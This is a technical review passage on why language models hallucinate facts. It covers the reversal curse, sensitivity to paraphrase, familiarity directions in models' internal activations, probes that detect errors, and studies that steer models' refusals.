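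A model with no information about a person should fall back on how common each answer is overall. Suppose there are 100 equally common birthplaces. The usual measure of error, the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model that gives every city 1% has a loss of ln 100, or 4.61. A model that gives 50% to one city chosen at random and divides the rest evenly has an average loss of 5.24. In general, if p is the true distribution of answers and q is the model's prediction, the average loss for unseen people is

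$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

where H(p), the entropy of p, is the lowest loss anyone can achieve without knowing the person. D(p‖q) is zero if the prediction matches the overall frequencies and grows as it departs from them. An average loss above H(p) on unseen people is therefore a sign of misplaced confidence.

Early in training, the models' loss on unseen people matched this floor. It rose above the floor at about the time the models started to learn facts about the people in their training data. From then on, they gave wrong attributes for unseen people with high confidence. They were still less confident, on average, than about people from the training data, and Zucchet and colleagues conclude that this difference makes hallucinations detectable "to some extent". They plot averages for the two groups but do not measure how well confidence separates individual unseen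 people from seen ones, so there is no AUROC to compare with the benchmark results.

They also suggest that the difference may shrink as a network stores more people. With the same number of neurons, the internal representations of names would have to lie closer together, so an unseen name would be harder to distinguish from a stored one. They did not test this, but if they are right, a distance score based on those representations would have the same problem.

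Another of their experiments shows that a model may not know facts it was trained on. The training data contained biographies of 128,000 people, of whom 8,000 "celebrities" appeared more often than the rest. After training, the model was right about the celebrities but got only around half of the other 120,000 people's attributes right. Even a perfect detector of unseen people would have missed these errors, because everyone's biography was in the training data.

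### Predicting exposure from the question

*Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (Suslov, November 2026) tested whether a classifier can identify which people a model has learned about from the model's internal state. Suslov invented 2,000 people by combining 40 first names with 50 surnames, then fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, on questions and answers about half of them. An excluded person's first name and surname almost certainly both occur in the training data, attached to other people, so only the combination is new. After five passes over 155,844 question–answer pairs, the model correctly answered all 384 sampled training questions.

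Suslov then trained two small classifiers together while keeping the language model fixed. The first receives the model's final-layer vector at the end of the question and predicts exposure, meaning whether the question is about people in the training set, people outside it, or one of each. The second also receives the vector at the end of the model's answer, and labels the answer "reliable", "questionable" or "no training evidence". Suslov trained the classifiers on 10,000 examples and tested them on 2,000 examples about different people.

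| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exposure, all questions | 67–69% |
| Exposure, yes-or-no questions | 79–82% |
| Exposure, open questions | 46–47% |
| Label for the answer, all questions | 74–75% |
| Label for the answer, from the text alone | 55% |

The open questions matter most because they resemble what a user would ask, for example "In what year was Ada Dalewood born?" On these, the exposure classifier was only slightly more accurate than always giving the same label, which would have been right 39% of the time. The yes-or-no questions ask whether a stated claim is correct. They may be easier because the question already contains the fact, so the model's internal state can reflect whether the claim matches something it has learned.

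The exposure and reliability tasks have nearly the same labels. An answer about a person in the training set is labelled "reliable" if it matches the reference answer. Every answer about an excluded person is labelled "no training evidence", even if it is right, and every answer to a question about one person of each kind is labelled "questionable". In a control run, an untrained classifier that apparently always chose "reliable" was correct on 798 of the 800 test questions about people in the training set, so the language model had answered 798 of them correctly. The labels for exposure and reliability therefore differ on only two of the 2,000 test questions. In effect, both classifiers predicted exposure, and the reliability classifier probably did better because it also had the answer.

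Suslov also used a single random seed and picked the best test scores afterwards, so the accuracies are probably a little too high. Some excluded names may also have appeared in false claims during training, which would make the task harder than it looks. Even so, 47% on open questions is a poor result for a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples, both familiar and unfamiliar. A distance score has only familiar examples, so it would probably do at least as badly on names like these.

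### When a model can recite a fact but not answer a question about it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, kept the facts fixed and changed how they asked for them. They created the kind of biography data that Zucchet and colleagues later adapted. In the basic version, each of 100,000 invented people has one six-sentence biography, with the sentences always in the same order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach it the question format, and tested it on questions about the other half.

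The model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of each attribute in a biography with more than 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes over the data, did no better.

Varying the training text helped. The table gives the model's accuracy on questions about people it had not seen questions about before.

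| Training text for each person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One biography, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies, fixed order | 41% |
| Five differently worded biographies, random order | 96.6% |
| One biography, with questions about other people mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

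To explain the failures, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors at successive points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the employer was only about 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. When the model had been trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, accuracy was almost perfect as soon as the person's name had appeared. The model trained on single biographies had apparently learned something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta", and a question that contains only the name leaves out too many of those details. Birth dates fit this explanation, because they always came directly after the name and the model got 33% of them right.

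In Calderon and colleagues' terms, this model encodes the facts but does not know them. This is a retrieval failure, but that label could wrongly suggest that a cleverer question would help. Allen-Zhu and Li tried many fine-tuning settings and could not recover the facts from the name alone.

This is a difficult case for the idea that distance from the training data tracks what a model does not know. The model had seen the question format in fine-tuning, and had seen both the name and the fact hundreds of times. Any plausible distance score would have placed these questions close to the training data, yet about 90% of the answers were wrong. Rewriting the training text, with the questions unchanged, made nearly all of the answers right.

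Real training data are more varied than one fixed biography per person. They describe famous people in many wordings, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies for some people also improved answers about the others, who still had only one each. Web text also contains questions and answers, similar to the last row of the table. These results explain how a model can fail on a fact in its training data, but the 9.7% is not an estimate of how often commercial models do so.

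Models trained on sufficiently varied text recall facts about a person accurately even when the test wording is new for that person. Zucchet and colleagues tested each person's attributes with stock sentences that never appeared in that person's training biographies. A model trained on biographies of 83,000 people got 97.7% of the attributes right. However, the same sentences had appeared in training with other people's names, so the wording was new only in combination with the tested fact.

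### Facts that a model can give in only one direction

Varied wording does not help if every version states the fact in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, and in one group the name always came before the description.

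| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the question gave the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the data. This failure concerns facts stored in the model's weights, but models can easily reverse a statement that appears in the prompt.

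Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked for the child of a parent it had named, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Pfeiffer's son. The researchers could not inspect GPT-4's training data, and the model may have withheld some answers because it was trained to protect privacy. The Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, showed the same pattern.

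A distance score might catch some of these cases, because the name of a celebrity's parent is often obscure. But the name's obscurity would be a misleading reason to decline. For example, the model can state the fact needed to answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" if the prompt mentions Tom Cruise.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reversal curse persists after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. In the paper's experiments, training on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact, greatly improved performance on reversal tests.

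More recent work confirms both the problem and the kind of training that reduces it. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, report that ordinary next-token training still gives close to 0% accuracy on reversed facts, even though most of the other facts in their data appeared in both directions and so could have taught the models that such statements are reversible. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on pairs in which a fact with some words masked is followed by the complete fact. This raised accuracy to 45.0% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. When the masked words never included the first-named item, accuracy went back to 0%. The model apparently has to practise producing the first item from the second, and does not work it out from having learned to produce the second from the first.

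Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the internal vectors from which the models produce an answer in each direction. They used cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. Across 20 facts, the vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart on average. In Gemma, a linear classifier could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. The researchers interpret this to mean that a fact and its reverse are separate entries in memory, but they note that a linear test could have missed a more complicated link.

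*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B is a fair test only if the reversed statement follows from the original. The reverse of "Anna is Daphne's mother" is "Daphne is Anna's child", and a model that concluded "Daphne is Anna's mother" would be wrong.

Frontier models have a much smaller gap on well-documented facts. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. Reasoning before answering cut the difference from 9 points to 2. Well-documented facts, unlike the invented ones, have probably appeared in both orders somewhere in the training data.

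Calderon and colleagues go further and argue that models store the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. Their evidence is that, for all 13 models, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. But multiple choice lets a model use the association in the direction it originally learned. If the question is who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club and Oasis is one of the options, the model can start from Oasis and recall where the band first played. A model that reasons can do the same by listing several bands and checking each one. The results are therefore compatible with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe. On either interpretation, a wrong answer to a reverse question is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

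### Rewording, translation and context

Most users change a question much less than this, asking for the same thing in other words. The effect is usually small, as in the rephrasing tests of Calderon and colleagues, but it varies with the model and with how researchers choose the new wording. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found drops of 6 to 10 percentage points for two models of about 7 billion parameters on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The largest drop was for Mistral-7B on the easier questions, where it had scored 84% with the original wording. Those questions require some reasoning as well as recall, so the drop may not reflect trouble with stored facts.

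*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared each model's score on the original questions with its scores on 1,000 samples of paraphrased ones. No single paraphrase consistently raised or lowered accuracy. On older benchmarks, more models tended to do better with the original wording, as expected if those questions had leaked into the training data, but the trend was not statistically significant.

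Overall accuracy can hide changes on individual questions, because a rewording may make some answers wrong and others right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) counts the questions that a model answers correctly under at least one wording and those it answers correctly under all of them. In some cases, models answered another 30% of the questions correctly under some wordings but not all. This gap was smaller for stronger models but did not disappear.

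The study treats success under at least one wording as a sign of latent knowledge, which is too generous. Suppose a model has no information about a question but has a 5% chance of guessing the answer each time. With five wordings and independent guesses, it will be right at least once 23% of the time. Some of the additional correct answers probably reflect facts that the model could not retrieve under the other wordings, and some are lucky guesses.

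*Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a system that generates paraphrases to expose unstable answers. When Qwen2.5-3B was tested on simple factual questions, the paraphrases that made the model stop answering correctly were similar to the harmless ones in length and grammatical complexity, so these more obvious signs of unusual wording were of little use for predicting which paraphrases would fail. The analysis did not include embeddings, which contain more information than length and grammar.

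In *Knowledge After Collapse*, also from November 2026, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj compare the effect of wording with that of the preceding conversation. They selected questions that three small models had answered correctly in two different wordings. In a fresh conversation, the models answered 108 of 115 correctly in the original wording and 101 in a third wording. Most of the difference came from Llama 3.2 3B, which went from 49 to 44 correct out of 52, and Dutta and colleagues do not treat the difference as an established effect. The selection favours facts that the models know well, so rewording may reduce accuracy more on facts they know less well.

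Context had a much larger effect. Dutta and colleagues pressed the models to accept a false answer and, once a model had done so, asked the original question again. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases with the whole argument still in the prompt, and in 42 of 46 with a neutral exchange in its place. The final question was the same, so the fact was available to Llama and the conversation interfered with it. The other models did not show a reliable difference in this test.

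Unfamiliar context can also change what a model accepts as true. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked 21 models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true. They then put 100 other statements, presented as true, before the question. Some came from well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, and others were about places with made-up names, such as Norminsk. The statements with made-up names generally had a larger effect, and often led models to stop accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before.

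This is some of the better evidence for distance, because a prompt full of invented names is unfamiliar by any measure and the answers do get worse. But the models had judged the same statements correctly without the extra text, so the unfamiliarity predicted confusion rather than a missing fact. Removing the extra text would be better than declining to answer.

These experiments have tested translation less directly. When Allen-Zhu and Li added French versions of the biographies to the training text, accuracy rose from 9.7% to about 40%, which shows that translation is a useful way to vary training data. The result does not show whether a model that has read a fact only in English can give it in reply to a French question, which is what matters for a score that flags foreign-language prompts. The reversal results are a reason not to assume that it can, since a model may lack a connection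 that is obvious to a person.

### Missing facts and facts that are out of reach

The claim that models answer new phrasings of known material well is roughly right for ordinary rewording, if the training text stated the fact in varied ways and in the direction the question requires. It is wrong for facts that appeared in training in only one fixed text or one order. You can't reliably tell which case applies from how strange the question looks. "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" is plainly worded but falls into the second case, while the slang question about France's capital looks odd but asks for a fact that training text states in many forms.

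A wrong answer alone does not show whether a model lacks the fact or cannot recall it. To help distinguish the two, Calderon and colleagues supply the original passage or let the model reason before answering. In models designed for reasoning, reasoning first recovered only 5–20% of the facts the model had not encoded, but a much larger share of the encoded facts it could not recall directly. Across the frontier models, 10–20% of all the facts were available only with reasoning. Neither check is conclusive, because a passage can help a model guess and reasoning can let it infer the answer from other facts.

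If the model never stored a fact, the system should look it up or abstain, but if the model stored the fact and fails to recall it, more reasoning may be enough. A distance score computed from the question can't distinguish these two failures, and it would probably miss many of both kinds when the question is an ordinary one about a familiar name.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about distance scores, because most of them changed the text without measuring how far the embedding moved. Coda-Forno and colleagues measured distances between a model's representations of different facts, and Dies and colleagues did so for different groups of statements, but neither measured distance from a reference set that stands in for the training data. Suslov used the model's internal vectors but trained a classifier on them. The paraphrase studies, the original reversal experiments, and the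 work of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Zucchet and colleagues report no distance from training data.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could take facts that a model demonstrably knows, write many versions of each question, compute a distance score for every version, and check whether the versions the model gets wrong are farther from the training data than the versions of the same question it gets right. Comparing versions of one question would hold constant the fact, its fame and its difficulty. Differences in these factors make pooled benchmark results hard to interpret. Running the same test on invented people whom the model has never seen would show whether the score can also detect that the model lacks a fact when the wording of the question is familiar.

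## What the model's internal activations register

A model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a prompt, may be a better guide to what it does not know than the prompt's distance from a reference set. They depend on everything the model learned in training. Researchers have found that they contain a strong signal of how familiar a name is to the model. This signal is good at detecting people about whom the model has learned almost nothing, but much worse at detecting wrong answers about well-known people.

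### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They then searched for a part of the model's internal state that differed between known and unknown entities.

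Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an internal vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here b is a constant vector, d_j is a direction, and a_j(x) is the strength of that direction, which is zero for most directions at any one time. This sparsity often lets researchers match a single direction to a single concept. Ferrando and colleagues scored each direction by how often it was active on the last token of unknown names minus how often it was active on the last token of known names. A direction active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. They ranked directions by their lowest score across the four kinds of entity, which favours directions that separate unknown from known names in all four.

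The best "unknown" direction was active on Wilson Brown, a made-up player, and also on "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men". The last two differ from a famous name and a famous title by only a letter and a number, so a distance score that rises smoothly would probably place them close to the originals. The direction was also more active on song titles released after the models' training cutoff, which would be expected if the direction reflects what the model has learned.

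To test whether these directions influence behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of one direction to its internal vector. They used Gemma's chat version, which its developers had trained to decline some questions it could not answer, and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities of each kind. In the 2-billion-parameter model, adding the unknown direction raised refusals to almost 100%, while adding the known direction lowered them slightly. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that nothing could write to the unknown direction. Steering could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player, or invent an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously declined.

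The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before its chat training, so chat training apparently gave an existing familiarity signal a new use. The directions also affected recall. Adding the unknown direction made later parts of the network take less information from a name, even a famous one. These interventions were large, at around twice the length of the vector they modified. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

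Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of internal features, directions much like those above, is active by default and causes the model to reply that it has too little information. When a question is about something well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress that default. They stay inactive for the unknown name Michael Batkin, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude replied quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

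The same failure happens without intervention. If a name activates the "known entity" features but Claude has no other information about the person, those features can switch off the default refusal, and the model then produces a plausible but false answer. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so other mechanisms may contribute to such errors.

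Both studies found a signal about the entity, but a user asks about a particular fact. Under Ferrando and colleagues' definition, a player counts as known if the model can give his birthplace and team, even if it cannot give his date of birth. Because his name is familiar, a model whose refusals depend on the name will not refuse when asked for that date.

### Wrong answers that draw on real associations

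Cheang and colleagues divided wrong answers according to how much they depended on the name in the question. They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete 12,293 sentences about facts from Wikidata, such as a person's birthplace. In a transformer, attention is the mechanism by which one token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. The researchers ran each prompt a second time with attention to the name blocked, then measured how much the probabilities of the next token had changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

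$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and D measures how far one distribution departs from another. Suppose only two cities are possible. If blocking the name cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 90% to 10%, the divergence is 0.37. If it cuts the probability of "Portland" from 30% to 25%, the divergence is about 0.002, because the prediction barely depended on the name.

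A wrong answer counts as an associated hallucination if its divergence exceeds the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is an associated hallucination. Obama has strong links to Chicago but was born in Honolulu. "Portland" for Brenda Johnston is unassociated. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. An error has to depend on the name more than the average correct answer does to count as associated, so the unassociated group probably includes some errors that also draw on real associations.

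Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The first three rows of the table show probes trained on internal activations, and the last two show single numbers that can be computed without access to the model's internal state.

| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
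| Vector at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Vector at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The probes for LLaMA had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.58 to 0.69 on associated ones, even though the researchers trained separate probes for each kind. Page views, the measure of fame that Mallen and colleagues used, performed close to chance on associated errors but reached 0.87 on unassociated ones, so much of the probes' success on unassociated errors could come from detecting whether a name is famous.

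The mix of errors changes with the subject's popularity. From the least-viewed subjects to the most-viewed, associated errors rise from 1% to 14% of LLaMA's answers, unassociated errors fall from 94% to 34%, and correct answers rise from 5% to 52%. Associated errors therefore make up about 1% of all errors on the least-viewed subjects but 29% on the most-viewed. Users probably ask more often about popular subjects, so a test made up mostly of obscure names would overstate how well these signals work in practice.

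The researchers also fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse, using 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, paired with refusals, and 1,000 that it had answered correctly, paired with the original answers. On new questions, the tuned model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It refused those that had led to associated errors no more often than those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When trained on associated errors instead, the model refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones.

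If these rates apply equally at every level of popularity, tuning on unassociated errors would reduce the error rate among answered questions about popular subjects from 48% to about 31%, but the model would also withhold 15 of every 52 correct answers. Around three fifths of the remaining errors would be associated. More examples of the same kind probably wouldn't remove these errors, because nothing in the model's training examples distinguishes them from correct answers.

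These results come from short sentence completions by two small open models. Longer answers, or models that reason first, could give different proportions. The evidence that associated errors and correct answers share a process is also partly circular, because the researchers used attention to sort the errors. To address this, they altered the vectors at the name and at the last token separately, and found that those vectors mattered about as much for associated errors as for correct answers.

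### Where the unknown cases lie

Scores that treat "far from the centre" as "unknown" face a problem because the vectors for unassociated errors cluster together. Cheang and colleagues measured the similarity of last-token vectors within each group by their cosine, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In early layers, it was about 0.9 for all three groups. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated errors. Information about a well-known person moves the vector in a direction specific to that person. With little such information, the vector keeps more of what the prompts have in common.

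What follows for distance is an inference, since Cheang and colleagues did not test a distance score. Rescale all the vectors to length 1, and use the correct answers as the reference set. With an average cosine of 0.2 between them, their mean squared distance from their own centre is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. For unassociated errors, the mean squared distance from the same centre is

$$1 + 0.2 - 2s = 1.2 - 2s$$

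where s is the average cosine between an unassociated error and a correct answer. If s is above 0.2, the unassociated errors lie closer to the centre than the correct answers do, and a system that abstains far from the centre would tend to abstain on the wrong group. If s is below 0.2, they lie farther out and the system would work in the intended direction. The similarities within each group do not settle which is the case, and both are mathematically possible.

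Mahalanobis distance could still separate the groups if the cluster of unassociated errors were displaced along a direction in which correct answers hardly vary. But a developer would have to check this for each model and layer. It would be safer to collect examples of unassociated errors and measure closeness to their cluster, since Cheang and colleagues found that these errors cluster together. That requires labelled errors, which the usual distance method is meant to avoid.

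Vector length is another reason for doubt. At the name itself, vectors for unassociated errors were shorter than those for correct answers, by about 5% in the middle layers. A weakly registered name is therefore slightly closer to zero rather than farther from it. Distance methods that first rescale every vector to length 1 would erase this difference.

The vectors of associated errors largely overlap with those of correct answers, and probes trained on labelled examples reached 0.69 at best. A distance score doesn't use labels, so it would probably do worse.

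### Famous athletes and invented achievements

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and factual accuracy on the same people. The study used four models from the Bielik family of Polish language models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Each prompt asked in Polish for one sentence on who or what the name referred to.

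The main familiarity score needs no reference set. It measures whether activity at the last token of the prompt is concentrated in a few of a layer's neurons or spread over many. If a_i is the activation of neuron i, then

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

where IPR stands for inverse participation ratio. For four neurons with activations of 1, 1, 1 and 1, each p is 0.25 and the ratio is 0.25. For 3, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio rises to 0.58. Brzezinka also used the entropy of the p values, which is high when activity is spread out, and reported the better measure at the best layer.

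These scores separated famous names from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00 in every domain and at every model size. The table gives the figures for athletes and the number of famous athletes about whom all five sampled answers were correct.

| Model size | Famous vs obscure (AUROC) | Fully correct, strict marking | Fully correct, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.989 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
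| 4.5 billion | 0.994 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 1.000 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.971 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's internal state separated famous athletes from obscure ones almost perfectly, yet under strict marking the model did not answer fully correctly about any of the famous ones. In a typical error, it identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski correctly but added a world championship that he never won. Strict marking exaggerates the contrast because it also failed some answers that a length limit had cut off. Under lenient marking, with three acceptable answers out of five counted as a pass, the smallest model passes on 19 athletes and the largest on 41. Accuracy rises steeply with model size under either standard, while the familiarity score is already near its maximum in the smallest model.

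The near-perfect scores are partly due to an easy test, since the obscure people were lower-league athletes and the famous ones were national celebrities. Suslov's invented people were a much harder test because their seen and unseen names shared the same parts. In the Bielik study, the scores also separated obscure real athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, although the models presumably had little information about either group. The scores must therefore depend partly on the form of a name.

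Among the 42 famous athletes, no internal signal reliably separated correct from incorrect answers. A probe on the 11-billion-parameter model scored 0.93, but that figure is based on only nine incorrect answers. Other combinations of model and marking standard gave much lower figures, including 0.58 for one probe on the smallest model.

Brzezinka compares the concentration scores with semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how much the meanings vary. Semantic entropy detected incorrect answers with an AUROC of up to 0.87, which Brzezinka presents as success where the concentration scores fail. However, that figure covers all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, while the concentration scores were tested within the famous group. On the wider test, 84 of the largest model's 107 strict failures concern obscure or invented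 athletes. A concentration score with an AUROC of 0.97 on those and 0.50 on the other 23 would also reach about 0.87 overall. The comparison therefore doesn't show that semantic entropy is better at detecting errors about famous people.

The Bielik models rarely used their familiarity signal to abstain. Their 2,520 answers about athletes included two refusals and one hedged reply. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but Google's Gemma-4-12B, given the same prompts, refused in all five samples for 28 of the obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones.

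### Degrees of familiarity

The first study sorted names into separate groups, so it could not show whether the signal rises gradually with exposure. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested this with 1,200 real Polish entities, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. The twelve models tested came from four families. Bielik and PLLuM were trained extensively on Polish text, while Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are general multilingual models.

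A probe learned to separate the most popular entities from the invented ones, and Brzezinka then checked whether the probe's score rose with popularity among the real entities. The average rank correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57 for the Polish-trained models and at most 0.11 for the others. Size did not explain the difference, since the correlation for Qwen3 was 0.08 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.11 at 14 billion.

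Two comparisons support training data as the cause. The PLLuM models are existing models trained further on Polish text. This training raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36 for a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.10 to 0.28 for one based on Mistral-NeMo. The models' activations reflect changes in their training that a distance score from a fixed, separate embedding model would not.

The wording of a question affected the probes less than the name in it. Probes trained on questions in Polish or English kept 96–101% of their AUROC when tested in the other language. This is encouraging for novel questions whose answers the model knows, because a change of language need not make a probe classify a question as unfamiliar. But the names stayed the same, and the tests reused the entities from training. With new entities, the Bielik probes still kept 98–100% of their AUROC, while the Gemma-4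 probes kept 74–93%.

Familiarity also partly predicted whether answers would be right. Bielik's 11-billion-parameter model answered correctly 6% of the time for entities at the lowest level of popularity and 68% for those at the highest. Its familiarity probe predicted errors across all the real entities with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.81 for semantic entropy. The probe still had some predictive value after Brzezinka controlled for page views and the kind of entity, so it captured more than page views. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's AUROC for errors was 0.91, but this estimate is imprecise because the model was mostly right on only 7 of 240 entities.

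Brzezinka also steered Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the four models tested for refusals that ever refused. The steering vector was the average vector for famous athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones, and multiples of it were added or subtracted at one layer. Steering in one direction raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering in the other lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. Random vectors of the same size produced garbled text and no refusals, so the effect did not come simply from disturbing the model.

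This strengthens Ferrando and colleagues' evidence that a familiarity direction can control refusals. It does not establish that the model uses this direction in the same way when nobody intervenes, because Brzezinka applied the change at every step of the answer and tested it on the same 42 athletes per group used to find the direction. Gemma's refusals also varied with the type of entity. In the larger dataset, the model refused 52–64% of the time on real people but only 3% on cities.

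### How much hidden states add to the output

A developer who already has the model's answer and token probabilities may gain little from also reading its internal state. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this gain on two cybersecurity tasks. They built a strong error detector from the prompt, the response's text, length and format, token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated samples. Then they added a hidden-state probe and recorded the change in AUROC.

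In the first task, the model had to give the catalogue identifier for a described attack technique or software weakness. The second task was multiple choice. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The multiple-choice baseline includes the full response.

| Task | Output signals | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing an identifier | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
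| Multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The small gain on the first task is partly a ceiling effect. With a baseline of 0.971, a perfect detector could add only 0.029, so the hidden states closed about 14% of the remaining gap, similar to the roughly 17% they closed on multiple choice. The first task also measures something narrower than correctness, because Li and colleagues counted a response as an error only if it contained an identifier missing from the catalogue. A real identifier for the wrong technique passed. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the identifier string alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, partly because the same strings could occur in both training and test data.

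In the multiple-choice test, hidden states alone beat the combined output signals for both models, so the result favours hidden states more than the gain of 0.039 suggests. The output signals included agreement between several samples, which takes extra computation, while a probe can read activations that the model has already produced. However, Li and colleagues read the hidden states at the answer, for example at the chosen letter. Their results are therefore relevant to checking an answer after the model has given it, but provide little evidence about deciding from the question alone whether to answer.

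### Evidence that probes read correctness

Other researchers argue that internal states do carry information about whether an answer is right. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes two findings that support this view. In one, a probe that reads the activation vector just after the question predicts success on trivia better than chance, though it does less well on mathematics. In the other, from the *Inside-Out* study, a model could rank the correct answer highest internally and still consistently fail to produce it. If so, the internal state contains information about the truth that the output lacks.

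A probe on the question can succeed by learning which questions are hard, as Seo and colleagues' small encoder did. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by training probes to predict whether a target model will answer correctly. Some probes use the target's own hidden states, and others use those of a different model given the same question. If probes only measure general difficulty, the other model's states should work just as well.

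On full test sets, another model's states were mostly as good as the target model's own at predicting whether the target would answer correctly. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal of one model's success would usually predict the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that only one of the two models got right. On these, the target's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions, which held in all nine combinations of target model and dataset. They had no advantage in mathematics.

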